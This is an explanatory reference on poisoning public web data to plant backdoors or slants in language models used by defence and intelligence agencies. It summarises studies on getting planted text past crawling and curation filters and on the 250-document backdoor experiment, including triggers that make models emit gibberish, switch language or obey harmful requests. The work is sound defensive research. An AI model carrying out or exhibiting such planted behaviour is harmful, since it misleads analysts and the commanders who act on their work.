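# Poisoned web data as a route into defence and intelligence AI systems

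## How text from the public web ends up in defence and intelligence systems

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from large collections of text, most of it from the public web. Defence and intelligence agencies now use these commercial models to sort intelligence, draft reports and help plan strikes. Anyone can publish on the web, including those agencies' adversaries, which makes data poisoning possible. Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of content in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. How serious this risk is depends largely on what happens to text between the web page and the government user.

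### From a web page into a model

A harmless example is a paragraph on a harbour authority's website that gives the depth of the main channel and the year it was last dredged. At this stage, anyone can read the paragraph, and the authority can correct it or take it down.

Some weeks later a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies the page into a web crawl, an automated copy of a large part of the public web. The best-known public crawl is Common Crawl, which a small American non-profit runs and anyone can download. AI companies use Common Crawl and also make private crawls of their own. At least two copies of the harbour paragraph now exist, and the harbour authority controls only one. If the authority corrects the depth next year, the old figure stays in the old crawl. A researcher can look the page up by its address in Common Crawl, but not in a company's private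 crawl.

A raw crawl is mostly junk, such as menus, adverts, spam and thousands of copies of the same press release. Curation turns it into a training set by extracting text, filtering it and removing duplicates. Software strips the harbour page down to its sentences, identifies the language, scores the text for quality and discards it if the set already holds something nearly identical. Curation removes most of a typical crawl, so the harbour paragraph may well be discarded. The model's developer controls this step. Some research groups publish their filters along with the resulting dataset, but the makers of the leading commercial models generally don't. An outsider who finds the harbour paragraph in Common Crawl therefore can't tell whether a given model was trained on it. That would require provenance, a record of where data came from and what happened to it on the way.

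If the paragraph survives, it is used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is high and grows as *p* falls. For each large batch of text, the training program averages this penalty and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to reduce it.

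A paragraph of a hundred tokens contributes a hundred of these penalties. Some makers of open models have reported training sets of more than ten trillion tokens, and in a set of that size the harbour paragraph is one part in a hundred billion. So small a share probably doesn't matter if the text is a stray fact that appears once. Researchers have run experiments to test whether the same is true of text that someone wrote in order to have an effect.

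Before pretraining, a checker with access to the data can read it. Afterwards, any effect a particular paragraph had is mixed into the model's weights with the effects of everything else, and a checker without the data can only test how the model behaves.

A freshly pretrained model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. In the later stages, called post-training, the developer uses chosen examples and feedback to make the model follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Staff, contractors and other models produce this material, which the developer controls and seldom shows to outsiders. The harbour paragraph is not part of this material, but any effect it had on the weights must survive post-training to remain in the finished model. The survival of a planted behaviour through later training on clean data is called persistence.

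Government customers often get their own version of a model. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes the models now reaching US military users as "military-tuned". Such tuning normally means more post-training. Repeating pretraining for a single customer would cost far too much, so the government version was presumably pretrained on the same web text as the commercial one.

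### From the model to the analyst

The finished model is a set of files. For government use, the developer or a cloud contractor copies those files onto servers inside a government network, and the government then controls access to the model and keeps the logs. Scientific American reports that a new model must pass strict security reviews before it is used on a classified system. Reviewers can examine the software, the servers and the supplier, but they can't read the training set unless the developer hands it over, because it isn't in the files. Cutting the network off from the internet helps keep secrets from leaking, but it doesn't remove the influence of text the model learned from months or years earlier, when it was being trained as an ordinary commercial product.

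When an analyst asks about the port, the model's answer may include the channel depth with no sign of where the figure came from. Many systems add retrieval, which means looking up documents when a user asks a question, rather than learning from them in training. The analyst may then get a link to the harbour authority's page and can open it to check the depth. The link is less helpful for checking the parts of the answer that still depend on the model's weights, such as what to stress and what to leave out.

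### Which commercial models, and for what

The public record is most detailed for the United States. A presidential memorandum directs national security agencies there to adopt commercial and open-source models faster, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

The most widely used service is GenAI.mil, a general-purpose chatbot site for staff of the Pentagon (the US defence department, also called the Department of War since September 2025). It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* records the later addition of Grok for Government and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil. Use has grown fast. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reported 1.5 million users in June. Gizmodo's *US Military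 Rolls Out Custom Versions of ChatGPT and Grok for ‘Warfighters’* reported more than 1.7 million, out of a workforce of over 3 million, when the new models arrived at the end of August. In September a senior official said the site had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported a much smaller core of heavy users. All these figures come from the Pentagon, which is keen to show that the service is popular.

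It is less clear how those people use it. One known use is writing reports to Congress. GenAI.mil is cleared for Impact Level 5, a Pentagon cloud security grade that covers sensitive but unclassified information. The announcement of ChatGPT Mil mentioned planning without specifying whether that included military operations. When reporters asked about intelligence analysis, targeting and decisions on the use of force, an official repeated the security level without addressing those uses, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*.

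In a separate effort, the Pentagon signed agreements on 1 May 2026 with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their models on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The White House later counted eight companies. The stated purposes were data synthesis, situational awareness and "warfighter decision-making". In May, it was unclear when the models would arrive on those networks (Obis, 2026, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*).

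Commercial models come closest to combat in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that gathers military data for analysts and commanders. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military has used Maven for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict.

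Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, denies that a chatbot chooses targets. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that planning a thousand strikes in a day once took fifty people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Palantir sells the system, so the figures deserve some caution. If they are even roughly right, far fewer people now look at each step, and fewer can notice when a model's contribution is wrong.

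Sankar said the Pentagon uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Palantir also uses Nemotron in a product for government agencies, according to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*.

Until this year the main model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon used it to analyse intelligence data, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries a BBC report. Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused them, designated the company a supply chain risk in February 2026 and began removing its products. Nobody alleged poisoned data, but the episode shows how long it can take to remove a model already in use. The Pentagon stopped using Claude eight months after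 the designation, past an end-of-August target, because it was built into several different systems, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's reporting. This was a planned phase-out, and an emergency removal might go faster.

Probasco lists Russia, China and Israel as adopters of AI decision-support systems, a category that includes much more than commercial language models. Probasco also cites a report that Iran has used commercial models to find and target US bases.

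### Four routes of attack

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) uses "data poisoning" broadly, to include tampering with finished models and with the sources that models consult. Distinguishing four routes is more useful to a defender because they call for different protections.

- Public web data used in pretraining. The attacker publishes text and waits. This needs no break-in, but the attacker has no say over whether a crawl picks the text up or curation keeps it.
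- Post-training data. The attacker gets at the examples or feedback that a developer uses to shape the model's conduct. These sets are far smaller and the developer watches them more closely, so the attacker usually needs some kind of access.
- Documents read through retrieval. The attacker places text where the system will look it up. The effect can be immediate, and it ends when the document disappears from the index, because the model itself never changed.
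- Tampering with model files. Someone alters the weights, or swaps one file for another, between the developer and the user. Digital signatures and controlled delivery are the usual protections.

This reference is about pretraining on public web data. The distinction between this and tampering with a finished model or looking up web pages while answering matters to a buyer because the safeguards differ. A valid signature on a model file proves that the file is the one the developer shipped, but does not show what the developer trained it on. A chatbot that repeats propaganda may have absorbed it in training or may have just looked it up, and removing the offending page fixes the problem only if the chatbot looked it up.

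### Backdoors and slants

Poisoned pretraining data could do two rather different kinds of damage.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. If 150 of 200 such prompts produce it, the rate is 75%. This rate means little unless it is compared with the rate on similar prompts without the trigger. If the behaviour also appears on 70% of those, the trigger has little effect and there is hardly a backdoor. In a working backdoor, the rate without the trigger is close to zero, which is why ordinary testing misses it. Hershkovitz calls this kind of threat dormant poisoning and worries that an adversary could put it in place long before a crisis and leave defenders unsure whether any given model is clean.

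A slant is a lasting tilt in a model's answers on some subject, and it needs no trigger. To detect one, testers ask the model many questions on the subject and compare its answers, on average, with those of a model that never saw the suspect text, or with some other baseline. A single answer rarely proves a slant, since each one may be defensible on its own. But anyone who thinks to test the right subject, in the right language, with enough questions can find it.

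The two are harder to tell apart when the trigger is a topic, such as a certain country, and the model behaves normally until someone mentions it. But they still matter most in different places.

Backdoors matter most for agents, which are models that take actions, such as running commands, as well as writing text. An agent reads a lot of material that nobody has checked, so a trigger has many chances to reach it, and one bad action can do harm before a person looks. It is hard to say how exposed the Pentagon is. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no API access (the connection through which other software calls a model) and said, "I can't build agents". The same article carries a photograph from July of the GenAI.mil task force training sailors to build AI agents. Access may differ between users, but the Pentagon clearly intends to use agents.

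Slants in a model's output matter most for analysis. An analyst reads the output before anyone acts on it and would probably notice sudden strange behaviour. A consistent slant in how the model describes a disputed border is much harder to notice, particularly for someone who reads dozens of summaries a day and never sees the text behind them. Checking other sources may not help much because, as Hershkovitz points out, people and models both draw on sources such as Wikipedia, so both can reason from the same corrupted information.

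Similarly, if Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT learned from overlapping copies of the web, their opinions are not independent, and a slant in the shared text could appear in all three. The Air Force Personnel Center presents the choice of these models as a chance to get a first, second and third opinion. Each company curates its data differently, so the overlap in what they kept might be large or small. Having several vendors still protects the Pentagon if one of them falls behind or has a dispute with it.

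### What the public cannot see

Nobody outside the companies can measure that overlap, because the training data of the leading commercial models is secret. This is the biggest gap in the public evidence. Outsiders can study Common Crawl and the few models whose makers release their data (Nvidia has published much of the pretraining data for some Nemotron models). For Gemini, Grok or ChatGPT, they can't check whether a given page was included, how many copies of it survived curation, or how the developer handled anything suspicious it found. A government buyer may be able to negotiate more access, but the public can't tell whether any has. There is also no full public account of which model handles which task on classified networks. Some critics would avoid the problem by keeping military systems entirely separate from commercial models.

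Evidence of actual incidents is also thin. As of April 2026, when Hershkovitz's memorandum appeared, no government appears to have publicly confirmed that poisoned web data had compromised a defence system. Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry supported the work, and Hershkovitz had every reason to include a military case if a good one existed, but none of the memorandum's four cases involves a defence system. They are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted through conversation in 2016; manipulations of Wikipedia and of LAION, an image dataset, from 2023; the Russian-linked Pravda network of websites; and a 2018 research study on dosing the drug warfarin. These cases support Hershkovitz's claim that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" for public data and civilian models, but not for military ones.

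Four representative cases are only a sample, so they can't rule out a confirmation that came later or attracted little notice. Silence from governments wouldn't prove much either. Investigators who had the model files but not the training data could observe strange behaviour without being able to tell which text, if any, had caused it, and a government that did identify the cause might well classify it.

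## Whether planted text reaches a training set: two studies

Most research on data poisoning assumes that the attacker's material is already in the training set and measures the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could get anything into a widely used dataset in the first place. A security conference published the paper in 2024, and government guidance still repeats its findings. The paper is now partly out of date. The datasets it covers were mostly collections of captioned images, and some of their maintainers have since added the protections it called for.

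### Checked on one day, copied on another

The first finding is that a page can change after a dataset has listed it. Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would cost too much and raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants the dataset has to download the pictures from the original sites, perhaps years later, and gets whatever those sites hold by then. Some of the sites will have new owners, because the previous owners let their domain registrations lapse.

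Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets. The share of material at lapsed addresses ranged from 0.29% in a dataset released in 2022 to 6.48% in one from 2010. The share grows as a dataset ages, but one dataset already included lapsed addresses on the day of its release because compiling the list had taken nearly a year. People were still downloading the old lists. The team logged requests to a few lapsed addresses, answering each with an error message, and in six months counted more than 800 downloads that a hostile owner could have tampered with.

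The second finding is that someone can alter an editable site just before it is copied. The main example is Wikipedia. Developers usually train on a periodic copy of it, and although volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, a bad edit stays in the copy permanently if the copy is made before they undo it. The copying followed a predictable timetable, so an attacker could have timed edits to be included. Carlini and colleagues estimated that bad edits to about 6.5% of English articles could have got into a copy this way. They expected the real figure to be lower because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and bans abusive accounts. They made no edits themselves.

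The team also looked for signs that someone had already exploited the first weakness, and found none. In one dataset, for which they had the original images, they searched for sites where both the owner and the images had changed. The only real match belonged to a domain speculator who was showing adverts. In a much larger dataset, more than four million sites had at least one changed image. The team sampled a few thousand of these sites and found nothing malicious. So probably nobody had exploited the weakness crudely and on a large scale in those two datasets by 2022. The search wouldn't have caught a handful of careful changes, and it didn't cover text.

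### What the warning changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now come with checksums. A checksum is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the maintainer publishes the checksum each picture had when the list was made, users can discard every picture that no longer matches. The team also added this check as an option in the most popular download program.

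Requiring images to match their checksums discards much of the data. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a user who required a match would lose about two thirds of the dataset. Websites often resize and recompress images, which makes them fail the check just as tampering would. The maintainers of one dataset kept the checksums optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Three more datasets came out after the paper first appeared, and none had checksums.

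The conference's reviewers cautioned that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it exposes no fundamental flaw in the checks themselves. The authors agreed, but replied that the checks were missing from "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". For practical purposes the authors' point matters more, because a check that the supplier could have run but didn't gives a buyer no protection.

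For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back to include later corrections from trusted moderators. By their figures, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues don't report whether Wikimedia changed its procedure.

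These remedies do little for text from a general web crawl. Common Crawl stores the contents of pages, so later users get what the crawler saved, which mostly avoids the problem with lists. But there is no trusted original to compare a page with, and no moderator reads billions of pages. In the harbour authority example, a checksum could prove that the stored page is the one the crawler saved, but not that the channel depth on it was right or that the authority wrote it. Carlini and colleagues suggested trusting an item only if it appears on many separate sites, but left the details to others.

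They also didn't follow any material through curation, and planted text that a filter throws away does no harm.

### Three steps and a product

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, took up that question in July 2026. The team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its models and data openly, considered text that third parties post on pages they don't own. Such text has to get through three steps to reach a training set, and the team estimated the chance of each:

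*P*(included) = *P*(page accepts outside text) × *P*(crawl and text extraction keep it) × *P*(filtering lets it through)

The second and third probabilities apply only to text that has passed the earlier steps. Multiplying the measured values gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.0013. Out of a thousand crawled pages, 34 accept outside text, the text survives extraction on about 24 of those, and one or two of these pass the filters.

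For the first step, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found signs on 3.4% of them that visitors could post text. They looked for these signs in the page code and did not test whether a stranger's post would appear. They accept that the figure is probably too high, because it can include sites that block automated posting on the server or whose owners review every submission first.

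The second step is a simulation, because posting test material on real sites could have harmed their users. The team took stored copies of pages that already carried visitors' text, replaced that text with their own, and ran the extraction software. The planted text survived on 71.9% of the pages. The team also posted to practice sites on their own machines to confirm that such text ends up in what a crawler saves. The simulation does not account for how long planted text must stay up on a live site before a crawler next visits. Some owners would delete it before then.

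The team filtered the pages with the rules behind Dolma 3, an open training set from the same institute. General rules about length, repetition and odd symbols kept 28.8% of the pages. Filtering by language then kept 40.4% of those, and filtering by quality score kept 47.1% of the remainder, leaving 5.5% of the original pages.

The language filter discards pages that aren't in English, whether or not anyone has tampered with them, so the 5.5% figure doesn't measure how well filters catch planted text. A developer building a multilingual model would keep many of those pages. The ordinary visitors' text that the team had replaced is a better comparison. It got through filtering 7.2% of the time, and the team does not consider the difference significant. The filters removed most pages, but the planted text had little effect on which ones, because filters score whole documents and a short passage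 in a long page seldom changes the score much. The team also tried rewording the test text over several rounds in response to the filters' decisions, but survival did not improve significantly.

### How to read the 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives the result as 0.15%, while the calculation yields 0.13%. Rounding can't explain the difference and the authors don't comment on it, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

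The 0.13% figure is the chance that planted text ends up in the training set if someone tries to place it on a page picked at random from the crawl. It does not mean that 0.13% of any training set is poisoned. That share of crawled documents would be affected only if someone had posted successfully on every page that takes outside text.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than the whole of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of documents in a dataset. It still shows that Wikipedia, the focus of much of the earlier work, is a small part of a model's training data.

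A small share of planted text can still be a risk, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in one experiment, whatever the size of the training set. But text that reaches the training set may not affect the finished model. In the small models that Graf and colleagues trained, post-training weakened the effect.

### Where planted text fails

The same method can also rule out a suspected route. Graf and colleagues applied it to the adverts that automated networks place on other people's pages, which could in principle put text on thousands of sites at once. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty, because an advert loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them.

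Some other crawlers do, so the team revisited 10,000 of the pages with software that behaves like a full browser. Most slots now filled, but three quarters of them held the advert in a sealed frame that text extraction can't read. A few contained readable text, but it was the advertising network's own filler and stray bits of code, none of it written by an advertiser. A defender can therefore give this route a low priority, at least for text. This result also makes the 0.13% figure more believable, since the method evidently doesn't produce an alarming number everywhere it is applied.

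Some developers now add another obstacle to planted text by having a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. About 1% of the garbled or mechanically repeated passages survived rewriting, and a fixed trigger phrase survived in 6.7% of documents. But when the planted text was a plain claim that one company was better than another, it survived in 65.3%. This is to be expected, since rewriting is meant to change the wording and keep the meaning. Rewriting should therefore help against backdoors with an odd trigger, but much less against slanted claims.

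### Faulty text in a real crawl

Simulations do not settle whether deliberately bad text gets through in practice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Some people who object to AI companies taking material from the web run sites that feed crawlers faulty or meaningless text. The researchers, most of them at the CISPA security institute in Germany, looked for this text in Common Crawl's releases for January to June 2026 and confirmed 564 distinct documents from three sources.

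Nearly all of it was machine-generated nonsense meant to waste crawlers' time. Only 14 of the documents came from a service designed to corrupt training data. The site operators had put the text there themselves, so the finding is not evidence about the first of Graf and colleagues' three steps. It does show that Common Crawl can collect such material without anyone breaking into a site.

The team then searched part of FineWeb, a large public training set made from Common Crawl, and found one page of the nonsense among more than 443 million documents. That is about what they had predicted, since Common Crawl had saved 36 such pages in the months they searched, and about 3% of pages from that source survived their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. The result gives some support to estimating survival by simulation, as Graf and colleagues did.

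Zhang and colleagues' results give much less support to a single survival rate. They ran the same body of faulty prose through three public curation pipelines, which kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it. The filters removed most of the rejected text because it was laid out like technical documentation, and they often rejected real documentation for the same reason. None of the pipelines rejected the text for being wrong. A public pipeline for computer code accepted 93.6% of the samples meant to be faulty and 95.0% of ordinary code, although people who checked some of the samples meant to be faulty by hand found errors in two thirds of them.

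These results fit Graf and colleagues' comparison of planted and ordinary text. Curation checks whether a document is well formed, and a competent adversary can write well-formed text. How much of that text gets through depends mainly on rules that people chose for reasons other than keeping it out.

### What developers and site owners could do

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to curation:

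- Treat visitors' text separately from the rest of the page, either by removing it or by giving it stricter filters of its own.
- Give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account.
- Compare copies of the same page from different crawls, and flag those where new visitors' text has appeared.

They did not test any of these. Removing all visitors' text would be simplest and would close this route, but a lot of useful writing on the web is in people's replies to each other. The removal also has to happen before software turns the page into plain text, because after that nothing marks where the owner's words stop and a stranger's begin. The third proposal would flag many innocent pages, so a flag would be a better reason to inspect a page than to delete it.

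Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating posts. A few software platforms run a large share of these sites, so changing their default settings could have a large effect. A defence ministry can't order either group to act, but it can ask a supplier which of the three changes its curation includes. Zhang and colleagues would also check whether the content is correct, which is feasible for code, where a test can show whether it runs as described, but much harder for a claim about a border dispute.

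### From public crawls to private ones

These measurements all come from public data and public filters. Without knowing more about developers' own crawls and filters, it is hard to judge how far the measurements apply to the commercial models that governments buy. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which helps a little.

The training data for at least one leading model includes text from Common Crawl. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl text and pages collected by the company's own crawler, GPTBot. It describes the data as multilingual and filtered for quality and safety, but gives no filtering rules. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) names its own crawler, ClaudeBot, and gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026. Google (2026) also reports using its own crawlers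 in its summary for Gemini 3 Pro, and describes the sources only in broad terms, such as educational and government sites.

The public figures for the three steps don't apply equally well to these companies. Outside text is an ordinary feature of the web, so private crawlers will also collect it, though not necessarily on 3.4% of pages. Many site owners now block AI companies' crawlers, which changes the mix of pages collected in a way outsiders can't measure. Extraction probably differs less, since every developer has to get sentences out of the same kind of page. The public figures are least reliable as a guide to filtering. Three public pipelines range from 0.1% to 50.8% on the same text, so the 5.5% from Dolma 3 can't be used as an estimate of OpenAI's or Google's rate, which could be much lower or much higher.

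Carlini and colleagues' first finding may still matter for images. OpenAI says it also used public image-text datasets from third parties, but it doesn't say whether any of them were lists of web addresses or, if so, whether it checked the downloads against checksums. A company that saves pages as it crawls them is less exposed to later changes, but it has no more assurance than Common Crawl that a page wasn't already poisoned when it was crawled.

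The summaries could be much more useful. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they should list the top 10% of the domains a developer has scraped. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, which grades the summaries, reported in August that no developer had named the sites it crawls (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most cited Common Crawl without saying which release they had used. OpenAI collected data for GPT-6 Astra until August 2026, so the faulty documents that Zhang and colleagues found in that year's releases could have been in what it downloaded, but nobody outside the company can check without knowing which releases it used.

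AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a later count, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. GPT-6 Astra gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, open-weight models of the kind the Pentagon also uses, gets B and C+. Only one entry, for two models from Pleias, gets the top mark of A+ in both categories. These grades measure disclosure rather than safety, so a model with a poor grade may have excellent filters.

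A government customer could ask the developer to run Graf and colleagues' test on the pipeline that produced the model, rather than settle for a summary. The test doesn't involve posting anything on the live web, so the developer could run it privately by putting harmless marked passages into stored pages and counting how many get through its filters. The developer could then give the customer the survival rate without handing over the training data or the filtering rules.

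## The 250-document experiment

Text that gets through curation does harm only if there is enough of it to change the model. Until late 2025, researchers usually expressed that amount as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, or a billion tokens in every trillion. It justifies this figure with Carlini and colleagues' estimate for Wikipedia, which implies that an attacker could reach about 0.27% of a training set in which Wikipedia makes up 4.3%. The argument depends heavily on the dataset, since Wikipedia is a far smaller part of Dolma 3.

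A simple backdoor still worked when the team cut the share of poisoned data to 0.001%. But they trained all their models, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters (weights), on the same 100 billion tokens. Since 0.001% was a million tokens for every model, the results couldn't show whether the attack depended on the share of poisoned data or the amount. If it depends on the share, a larger training set offers protection because an attacker has to supply more poisoned data, and 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token set is ten billion tokens. A larger set gives no such protection if the attack depends on the amount.

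### Seventy-two models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models; the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI; or Anthropic. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

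The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to vary the clean data without changing the model. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless: when the trigger appeared, the model's output was supposed to turn into gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many more worrying behaviours show up only after post-training. Their measure was perplexity, which comes from the same penalty that training uses:

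perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the next token was as hard to predict as a pick from 20 equally likely ones. Random text scores higher than fluent text. The team had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. In the 250-document runs, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The charts in Anthropic's account show an increase of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. If clean text diluted the poison, the effect should have been weakest in the 13-billion-parameter model.

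The timing supports the same conclusion. In the two largest models, the effect began to increase once the model had been trained on a little over 100 poisoned documents. In the smallest, it took about 150 to 250, and halving or doubling the amount of clean text made little difference to that number.

### Why percentages mislead

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and the largest model read 260 billion tokens in total. The sum for that model is:

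250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest model, the same 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the training tokens. The table lists these shares alongside the number of documents of the same length that an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens (approx.) | 250 documents as a share | Documents in a 0.1% share |
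|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

A threshold stated as a fixed share of the training data underestimates the number of poisoned documents needed for small models and overestimates it for large ones. If the threshold were 0.001% at every model size, about 70 documents would be enough for the smallest model and the largest would need about 1,500. In the experiment, 100 were too few for the smallest model and 250 were enough for the largest.

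The older results fit the newer ones fairly well when both are measured in tokens. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the threshold lay between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents). The comparison is rough because the two teams wrote their documents differently and the 2024 team measured the effect after post-training.

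A buyer should therefore take little comfort from a supplier's assurance that suspicious text made up less than 0.001% of the training data. It would be more useful to know how many suspicious documents the supplier found, how similar they were to each other, and what it did with them.

### Language switching and fine-tuning

Gibberish is a crude effect, so the team also tried a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. To avoid the expense of full pretraining, they took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poisoned text mixed in. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but this had little effect on the attack's success rate, which again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had read. However, the model needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same batch,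 possibly because it then made fewer separate adjustments in response to them.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a common part of post-training in which a finished model is trained further on a small set of examples. Here the planted behaviour was obeying harmful requests the model would normally refuse. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the result. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly. In a language-switching test on that model, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes.

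The team calls the number of poisoned examples needed "near-constant" in the title because the amount of clean data had a slight effect in fine-tuning. On the curves the team fitted, that number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a hundredfold increase in data adds roughly three to five examples. The team warns that other curves would fit the same points, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the number barely grows.

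Clean text had more effect when it came after the poison. When the team kept training the language-switching models on only clean data, the attack's success rate slowly fell. In one test the fall was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before. The speed of the decline also depended on how the poisoned samples had been spread through the earlier training, but the team had only three such cases and declined to say why. In fine-tuning, training on enough clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero.

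### What the experiment leaves open

Davies and Gal (2025), two of the paper's co-authors, write in an Oxford summary with the same title that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". This holds for the models the team trained, whose sizes the summary also gives, but as a general claim it goes well beyond the evidence.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) criticises the experiment for testing a simple behaviour, pointing out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. On this reading, the experiment makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model. Anthropic largely agrees. It says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger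 models or more harmful behaviours, and notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant insecure code or to get past safety training.

The gap in scale concerns data as well as model size. OLMo, the open model whose code Zhang and colleagues used, has a full training set of about two trillion tokens. That is nearly 300 tokens per parameter for its 7-billion-parameter version, whereas Souly and colleagues never went above about 40. Their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of about 40, with no sign that more clean data diluted the poison. The trend would have to hold over another factor of about 40 to reach the ten trillion tokens that some developers use. It may well do so, but Souly and colleagues did not test it.

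The experiment also assumes that poisoned documents are scattered randomly through the training data. Real training data has an order, and some developers save their best material for the end. The fine-tuning tests suggest that order can matter a lot, since poisoned examples all placed at the beginning mostly failed once clean ones followed. An outside attacker doesn't control the order, so assuming random placement could overstate or understate the danger to a particular developer. The team also put the documents straight into the training set, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have got through curation.

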